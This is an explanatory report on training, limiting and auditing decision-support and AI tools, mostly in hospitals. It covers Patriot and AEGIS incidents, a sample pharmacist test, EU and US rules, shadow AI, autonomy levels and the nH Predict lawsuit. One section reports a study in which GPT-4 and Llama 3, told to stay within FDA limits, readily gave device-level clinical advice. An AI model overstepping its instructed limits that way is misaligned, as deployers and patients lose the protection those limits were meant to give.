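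Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. This made sense because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. But critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook two allied aircraft for enemy targets and shot them down, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

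In some of these incidents the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. This human check did not catch the error because the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the machine. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Better drills would not have fixed that mismatch, because the drills were teaching crews to operate the system as the Army intended.

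The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each radar contact on an AEGIS ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that tells friend from foe may be malfunctioning, and describes training as "a never-ending process". It tells crews who doubt the equipment to get more aircraft to look at the contact, but to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come.

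Three years before that manual, in July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. The crew probably would not have fired if they had trusted the display more.

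The comparison is limited evidence about training, because the two services faced different threats in different wars and a handful of disasters cannot show which approach is safer overall. Kahn and colleagues note that both services have also used their systems successfully for decades. But the *Vincennes* shows that teaching people to distrust a system does not teach them when it is right. If a hospital reacts to an incident by telling staff to be sceptical of its triage software, a radiologist could make the same kind of error and leave a correctly flagged scan until later.

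### Detecting errors and understanding purpose

None of these experiments tested whether people understood what a system was for. The students used the aid to find faults, the physicians used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the nurses used the predictions to judge urgency. In each case, they used the tool for the task the researchers had set, but the accuracy of its output varied.

Operators who misunderstand what a system is for can cause harm even when its output is correct. Suppose the Kidney Review List gives a patient a 4% chance of a rise in creatinine, and a pharmacist who is good at catching errors checks the record and finds the figure sound. The pharmacist then relies on it to approve a full dose of a medicine that the patient's kidneys, already weak but stable, cannot clear. Practice in detecting errors would not have prevented this, and the successful check may have made the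 pharmacist more confident.

The simulator results give some reason to think that operators must practise two skills separately: spotting a wrong answer, and noticing when a right answer is being used for the wrong decision. Students who had learned to doubt the aid's silence did not go on to doubt its diagnoses, although both functions were on the same screen. If caution does not transfer between two functions of one system, it may not transfer between these two skills either. This is an inference, but a simple experiment could test it by giving some trainees planted errors, some trainees cases outside the aid's purpose, and some both, then testing everyone on both.

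The closest evidence comes from the AAA Foundation's driving experiment, in which some people who received accurate training that stressed a car's strengths still held false beliefs about what the system could do. Beliefs about a system's abilities are closer to an understanding of its purpose than beliefs about its error rate are.

### A sample session with a pass mark

The 90-minute session below, for ward pharmacists who will use the Kidney Review List, covers both skills. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

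In the first 10 minutes, before any teaching, each pharmacist writes down what the list is for. This shows the trainer which beliefs to address. The trainer then spends 15 minutes on the one-page label, giving the reason for each excluded use.

For the next 35 minutes the pharmacists work through ten practice patients on a copy of the list. The list fails on two of them, the same proportion as in the 2008 experiment. One is an unmarked patient whose kidneys are clearly failing, and the other has a percentage based on someone else's blood result. The trainer gives feedback after every few patients and asks what people saw in the record. The trainer should also explain that the list fails more often in this exercise than it will on the ward, or the pharmacists may learn to ignore it.

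The pharmacist then takes a 20-minute test on ten new cases, without help, and writes down what to do and why for each case. The last ten minutes are for going over the answers.

| Test case | Right answer | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "high", but the record looks normal | Review before noon, then rely on your own findings | |
| Not marked, and takes two medicines that can harm the kidneys | Review today, in the usual order | Yes |
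| Not marked, but creatinine has doubled since yesterday | Review now. The list has missed this patient | Yes |
| Two patients marked "high", at 35% and 60%. Which is more ill? | The list cannot say. Review both before noon | |
| The percentage comes from another patient's blood result | Work without the list and ring extension 4410 | |
| A patient aged 17 | Do not use the list, because nobody has tested it under 18 | |
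| On dialysis, at 2% | Do not use the list. The percentage has no meaning | |
| Not marked, and going home with a month of a new medicine | The list covers only 48 hours. Arrange blood tests as usual | |
| A doctor asks whether 4% makes a full dose safe | No. Work out the dose without the list | Yes |
| A radiographer asks whether 3% clears a patient for contrast dye | No. Use the normal kidney check | Yes |

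To pass, a pharmacist must get at least nine of the ten cases right, including all four essential ones. A pass mark of 80% would not be enough, because a false belief about the system's purpose causes the same mistake in every case it applies to. A pharmacist who thinks the percentage can settle questions about doses and scans would get the last two cases wrong and the rest right, and would pass with 80% while still holding the belief that the session should correct.

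The rule is hard to pass by luck. Someone who guessed between a right and a wrong answer on every case would pass less than 1% of the time:

(1/2)^4 × 7/64 = 7/1024 ≈ 0.7%

The first term is the chance of getting all four essential cases right, and the second is the chance of getting at least five of the other six. The rule also fails some people who understand the list. A competent pharmacist who makes mistakes on 5% of cases has about a 79% chance of passing, so roughly one in five such pharmacists will need a second attempt, with new cases. If many people fail the same case, the label or the teaching is probably at fault.

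Until they pass, pharmacists can review patients in the usual order without the list. This takes the hospital some extra time, and managers will be tempted to accept attendance instead of a pass. The physicians in Qazi's trial attended 20 hours of training, but their attendance did not show whether any of them could spot a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations create and maintain qualification standards for users' understanding. Such standards need to include a test that users can fail.

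No experiment has established how often to repeat the test. The hospital should repeat it when an update changes a fact on the label, and when someone returns from long leave or arrives from a hospital with a similar tool. Among the other pharmacists, it could retest a few after three months and a few others after six, then set the interval by when scores begin to fall. The hospital can learn little about the whole staff from one result per pharmacist, because the same sample-size limits apply as in comprehension tests.

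### What the law requires

Amendments in July 2026 weakened the EU AI Act's requirement for general AI training. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but no specific outcome is required. The firm says that in practice they need to document training and awareness programmes but do not have to certify each person's competence.

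Article 26(2) sets a stricter duty for high-risk systems. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The amendments left this duty in place, although it will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027. Training alone does not satisfy it. A call screener who fully understands a risk score still lacks the necessary authority if they expect to get in trouble for overriding it.

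Article 26(2) does not define competence or require a test. But the instructions that deployers must follow state the system's intended purpose, and it is hard to see how someone could oversee a system competently without knowing its purpose. A record of passed tests on cases inside and outside that purpose would be better evidence of competence than a list of who attended training, though a regulator might accept weaker evidence.

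In the United States, the main federal rule covers the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the operators of these systems well enough to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the product and to how the agency uses it, and agencies should repeat it at intervals they choose. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in writing.

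The memorandum covers a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital or a city police force. An agency could also argue that a score is not a principal basis for a decision because it is only one consideration among several. However, the American rule is stricter than Article 4 about what the training must contain. A general AI course with an attendance list might well satisfy Article 4, but not the American rule, which requires training specific to the product.

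## Limiting and checking use in service

A pharmacist who passed the test on the Kidney Review List may still open it for a 17-year-old months later, at the end of a long shift. The hospital's software could block this because it holds the patient's date of birth. Other uses outside the list's purpose don't show up in the record, so the hospital can find them only by checking what staff do with the output.

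### Turning the label into checks

Most lines on the list's one-page label can become a check in the software, though each check leaves a gap.

| Line on the label | Check in the software | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adults on general wards | Read the age and ward before calculating | The record still shows the ward the patient left this morning |
| Creatinine result from the past 24 hours | Show no percentage if the result is older | Someone filed another patient's result |
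| Not on dialysis | Look for a dialysis order | The patient has dialysis at another hospital |
| For ward pharmacists | Open the list only for that role | A pharmacist reads the percentage to a doctor over the phone |
| Not for choosing a dose | Hide the percentage on the prescribing screen | The pharmacist remembers it |

Checks on ages and blood results work well because the record contains this information. It doesn't contain the pharmacist's reason for opening the list, so software can only make it less convenient to use the list for the wrong purpose.

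A hospital also has to decide which limits staff may override. Nobody should be able to see a percentage for a patient on dialysis, but the hospital might let a senior pharmacist see one for a 17-year-old after typing a reason. Those reasons are early evidence of a use that staff want but the system's purpose excludes. But the override should take some effort, or the limit will be as weak as the part of Tesla's recall that owners could easily reverse.

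A blocked case must also look different from a low-risk one. If the list leaves out the dialysis patient without explanation, a busy pharmacist will see just another unmarked patient. An explicit message, such as "No percentage: on dialysis. Review today", is better but may not be enough.

### What clinicians do when a prediction is missing

Some designers propose hiding doubtful predictions so that they cannot mislead anyone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment.

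All clinicians treated their first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model scored how likely each cause was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the remaining 134, they hid the scores they knew to be wrong and a few correct ones (about 11% of the hidden scores), and showed a message saying the model "defers to you". The results below cover only decisions for which the researchers would hide the score.

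| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its rate without AI, but clinicians left out needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong scores. They had all ticked a box confirming that a missing score was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the causes still on the screen came to mind more easily, or that some clinicians still took a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. They add that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this illness.

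The experiment gave the method an advantage it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers looked up the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. Real software would have to rely on its own uncertainty, which would leave some confident errors on the screen. The cases without AI also always came first, so the order may explain part of the difference between cases with and without AI. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before left out 2 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, compared with 13 points for the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so it is weak evidence that practice solves the problem.

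Limiting a system's scope also withholds output, so patients whom the Kidney Review List blocks could get less attention than if the hospital had never bought it. The hospital should compare how soon pharmacists review these patients with how soon they review others. When an output is doubtful but within the system's purpose, the system can instead show it with a warning, like the traffic-light ratings that helped trained physicians.

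### Asking for a judgement first

Software can also require operators to commit to an answer before it shows them its recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the university department that led the research, describes a study published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. Physicians' accuracy held steady overall when the tool was wrong. But people who saw its recommendation before forming their own view deferred to it more. This was also true of physicians, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation.

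The method suits decisions that the operator would make anyway. A call screener in Allegheny County could enter a recommendation before seeing the risk score. The method doesn't suit a scan queue, because a radiologist who had already judged every scan would have no use for the queue.

Recording an answer both before and after staff see the output also lets a deployer count how often the output changed a decision. The screener who believed that the score had never changed one could have checked this record. The method takes time, and some staff will type anything in the first box to reach the second. It also does not teach staff what the system is for, so a person can form an independent view and then revise it because of a score that measures something else.

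### Language models and written instructions

Unlike a form with fixed fields, a chatbot accepts any question, so deployers often try to limit its use by adding instructions to the prompt. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within the FDA's rules for decision support that is not a medical device. Across a range of scenarios, both models readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices.

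The study appeared in 2025, but both models are now several generations old, so it cannot show how often a current model would do the same. The FDA has also moved the boundary since then, so some answers that counted as breaches in 2024 might be acceptable today. The study is still a good reason not to assume that an instruction works. A deployer can run the same test on the model it uses, asking each question several times because the answers vary, and can repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

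Limits outside the model are more dependable. A hospital that approved a model for drafting discharge letters could give doctors a button instead of a chat box. The button would send the patient's record to the model and return a letter, so doctors couldn't type questions about treatment. Separate software could then compare the draft with the record and mark any medicine or diagnosis that appears only in the draft. The model might still suggest angina in a letter about a broken wrist, but the doctor would see it marked as new.

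### When a limit sends people elsewhere

Delegates at the MHRA workshop recognised that strict limits may lead people to take their blocked questions to a general-purpose chatbot.

Whether a limit then does any good depends on how many people leave and what they find. Suppose a health app receives 1,000 questions a month outside its purpose and would answer 10% of them wrongly. The company blocks these questions, and a share *s* of the people go to a chatbot that answers 15% of them wrongly. The block reduces the number of wrong answers only if

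*s* × 15% < 10%

which means that fewer than two-thirds of the people may switch. If all of them switch, wrong answers rise from 100 to 150. With a chatbot more accurate than the app on these questions, the block would reduce wrong answers even if everyone left. The sum ignores people who give up and get no answer, some of whom needed one. It also ignores that the company can no longer see what they ask.

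These figures are invented, and the MHRA's account of the workshop contains no real ones. The delegates proposed that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice. That would remove the dilemma, but it would also take away the only advice some people can easily get. A workplace has more options than an app company. The blocked screen can show a pharmacist whom to ring about a dose, and if many people ring, the hospital learns that they need a tool it has not provided.

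### Tools that nobody approved

Staff may already have found an AI tool of their own. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers, collected between December 2023 and January 2024, from 357 physicians who used AI at work. Many described using tools that their employers had not bought and that were not certified as medical devices, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices. One physician had entered a patient's history and test results, without identifying details, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another had turned complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand.

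The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it shows what they used these tools for but not how many physicians used them. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a count for one large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 70 clinicians on its general medical team, 54 answered, and 36 of those used AI in clinical work without the hospital's endorsement. Even if no one who didn't reply used AI, that is just over half the team. Of the 36 users, 31 asked for possible diagnoses and 31 for help in choosing tests or treatments, though most did so in fewer than a quarter of cases.

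These clinicians may have understood what their tools were for. Twenty-eight of the 36 used OpenEvidence, which its maker markets to medical professionals, and only four used ChatGPT. Neither survey measured harm to patients. The hospital's problem is that it had written no statement of purpose for these uses, trained nobody in them and could not find them in its logs.

Petersson and colleagues argue that a ban alone is unlikely to work, because the benefits to a physician are immediate while the risks are delayed and fall largely on the employer. They recommend supervised trials and clear lists of permitted, recommended and prohibited uses. Their survey didn't test these measures, but the reasoning is plausible. A ban would also make staff less willing to answer later surveys. A deployer that wants to know what its staff use should survey them anonymously, as Bagla and colleagues did, and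 ask which questions they couldn't answer with the approved systems.

### From advice to action

An approved system can also gradually exceed its purpose as convenient features are added. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale for clinical AI. The table gives hypothetical examples of how the Kidney Review List might move up the scale.

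| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the Kidney Review List would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show each patient's creatinine results as a graph |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Mark whose medicines to review first |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order for a blood test, which a pharmacist confirms |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Order the test itself, up to once a day |
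| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the patient's testing schedule and adjust it over time |

Liu and Liu draw two important boundaries. Between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare actions that it can carry out once a person authorises them. Between A2 and A3, it starts to act without anyone approving the particular case. Each level applies to a task within a workflow, not to a whole product, so one program could advise on medicines and order blood tests by itself.

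The step to A2 is easy to miss because it looks like it just saves clicks. The list would still mark whose medicines to review first, so its statement of purpose would be true but incomplete. A pharmacist trained on version 3.2 could mistake the prepared order for a routine form, when it is in effect a recommendation to test. Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and confirming 40 orders with one click does not meet that standard. At A3 the list would no longer be decision support for blood tests, because no person would be making the decision.

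Liu and Liu propose a written record of what a system may do and under which conditions, modelled on the scope of practice that limits what a nurse or pharmacist may do. If a condition fails, the deployer withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, if laboratory results arrive hours late, the deployer could downgrade the system from ordering tests to flagging patients. Liu and Liu illustrate the proposal with documented systems and hypothetical cases, and say it still needs independent evaluation.

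### When a guide becomes a target

Managers can change what a system is for without changing the software. The clearest account concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The program estimates how long patients who have left hospital for a nursing facility will stay there, by comparing them with similar past patients.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict is a program for planning care. Coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, use it to arrange help at home and to decide when they will review whether insurance should keep paying. They can approve more care, but only a physician can refuse it, and the company says its physicians decide without relying on the program.

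The news site STAT found a different use in naviHealth's internal documents, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the insurance industry. For 2023, managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to averages, a coordinator could still let one patient stay longer, but only if another left sooner.

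A coordinator in that position could fully understand the tool and still treat the estimate as a limit, much as doctors treat NarxCare scores. The target would also make accuracy a misleading measure of the tool, because predictions become more accurate once staff work to make stays match them. A manager who checked only accuracy would conclude that the tool was improving.

The families of several patients are suing the company, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. The company denies this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a physician might have decided every refusal independently while the prediction influenced which cases physicians reviewed and when.

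A widely repeated "90% error rate" is also an allegation, and it is misleading. Potter explains that, according to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. Of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

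The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of refusing care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealthcare adopted both at once, the increase cannot show which of them was responsible.

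As of September 2026, no court had ruled on how the company used the program. The judge had dismissed most claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The March order requires the company to hand over documents on its internal AI review board and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care, but not the source code.

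UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline and required both sides to propose changes to others.

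A deployer checking its own system should examine the same kinds of documents that the court ordered the company to produce. A target for staff can contradict the system's stated purpose even if all the labels, manuals and training courses are correct.

### What to log

Most systems record their outputs. To detect a change of purpose, the deployer also needs to know who saw each output, where, and what they did next.

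| Record | Pattern to look for | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the person who opened it | Bed managers open the list every morning | Staff outside the purpose have found a use for it |
| Next action, with the time | A prescription within a minute of viewing the percentage | Staff use it to choose doses |
| Blocked cases and typed reasons | Twenty requests a month for 17-year-olds | Staff need a tool for younger patients |
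| Time until someone reviews unmarked patients | Reviews move from today to tomorrow | Staff take "not marked" as "healthy" |
| Time taken to confirm a prepared action | Forty confirmations in a minute | Nobody is authorising each case |
| Software version and any staff target | Outcomes cluster around the prediction | Managers have made the prediction a goal |

Each pattern has innocent explanations, so it is a reason to ask questions but does not prove misuse. For example, a pharmacist may prescribe a minute after viewing the percentage because both tasks are part of the same ward round.

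Staff may see a log of their every click as surveillance and start to work around it. The deployer should tell them what the log records and why, and should keep the results out of individual performance reviews.

Logs cannot capture a percentage read aloud over the phone. The workshop delegates suggested that outside clinicians and the wider health system could act as "smoke detectors", and that companies should read customer reviews for signs of unintended use. A family doctor who receives a discharge letter with a diagnosis that no clinician made is well placed to notice the problem, and can report it if the letter includes a contact.

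### The limits of the override rate

Many deployers watch how often operators override a system. The figure is easy to collect, but it proves little even about ordinary errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and operators override 1%. They can have stopped at most 100 of the 500 errors, so at least 400 pass:

10,000 × (5% − 1%) = 400

This assumes that every override is right. If only half are, 450 errors pass and operators also reject 50 good recommendations. A higher override rate is not necessarily better. Operators who overrode 5% of recommendations at random would stop only about 25 of the 500 errors.

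The override rate is even less useful for detecting a purpose mismatch. An override records disagreement with an output, but people can agree with an output and still use it for the wrong decision. The pharmacist who sees 4% and approves a full dose has not overridden the system, and neither has the radiologist who leaves an unflagged scan unread. A ward may have a 1% override rate because the system is nearly always right, because staff think its output is an order, or because they use it for a decision it was never meant to inform.

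A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because operators may be catching errors or may be rejecting sound answers to a different question from the one they are asking. Their reasons for overriding are more informative than the rate. For example, a call screener who overrides a high long-term risk score because "the child is safe tonight" is judging immediate safety, while the score predicts long-term risk.

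Watching the rate can also create a mismatch, as the belief in an unspoken limit on overrides in Allegheny County suggests.

### Auditing a sample of uses

To estimate how often staff use a system outside its purpose, the deployer has to examine individual uses. An auditor picks uses at random, reads the record of each, asks the operator within a day or two, "What did you use it for?", and compares the answer with the written purpose. For a scan queue, the auditor should sample scans rather than clicks, because the dangerous use involves no click and would be missing from a sample of clicks.

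Suppose the auditor examines 200 uses of the Kidney Review List and finds 14 outside its purpose, or 7%. The true share could be somewhat lower or higher. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval, where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* the number of uses and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.07 and *n* = 200, the interval for the true share runs from 4.2% to 11.4%. If pharmacists use the list 10,000 times a year, probably between about 400 and 1,100 of those uses are outside its purpose.

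The interval accounts only for chance in which uses were sampled. If ten of the 14 came from one pharmacist, the problem is more that person's understanding than the list, and the overall share is more uncertain than the interval indicates. Some uses will also be impossible to classify. If another 20 are unclear, the share in the sample lies between 7% and 17%, and the auditor should report both figures. Having a second auditor independently classify 50 of the uses will show whether the written purpose is precise enough to audit against.

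Random samples often miss rare dangers. A use that occurs once in 1,000 cases has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. The auditor should therefore also check the cases where a mismatch would do most harm, such as the unmarked patients who waited longest. Those cases can reveal a problem, but the auditor must leave them out of the percentage because they were not chosen at random.

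### After finding drift

Suppose eight of the 14 uses were decisions about doses, three concerned 17-year-olds, and three were by doctors deciding whether patients could go home. No single response would fit all 14.

The same day, the hospital should stop staff from using the percentage to set doses, because a wrong dose can injure someone before the next training session. It can do this by hiding the percentage and leaving only the marks on the list. It should switch off no more than it has to, because the list helps pharmacists find patients at risk.

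Retraining helps if the pharmacists believed that the percentage could settle a dose. If they knew it could not but had no time for the full calculation, retraining will change little, and the hospital needs to redesign the work, for example by putting a proper dose calculator on the same screen. Retraining will also change little if the cause is a target set by a manager, who has to withdraw it. The person who decides what to do about drift should therefore not be someone whose results depend on the new use.

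The list may be useful for the 17-year-olds, but nobody has tested it on them. The hospital and the provider could run it on such patients without showing anyone the output, then compare its percentages with what happened. If it performs well enough, the provider can extend the stated purpose, and the label, the training cases and the age check must change on the same day. Extending the purpose without the test would improve the audit figures without showing that the list works for these patients. A new purpose may also bring new legal duties, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that European law doesn't settle when a change to a certified learning system requires a new assessment.

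The doctors who used the list to decide whether patients could go home need different information, because the list covers only the next 48 hours. More accurate predictions for that period would not help them, so the hospital should stop this use and find out what they need to know before discharge.

A few months later, the auditor should examine another 200 uses. If the number outside the system's purpose falls from 14 to 9, the drop could easily be chance, but a fall to 3 would be good evidence that something had changed.
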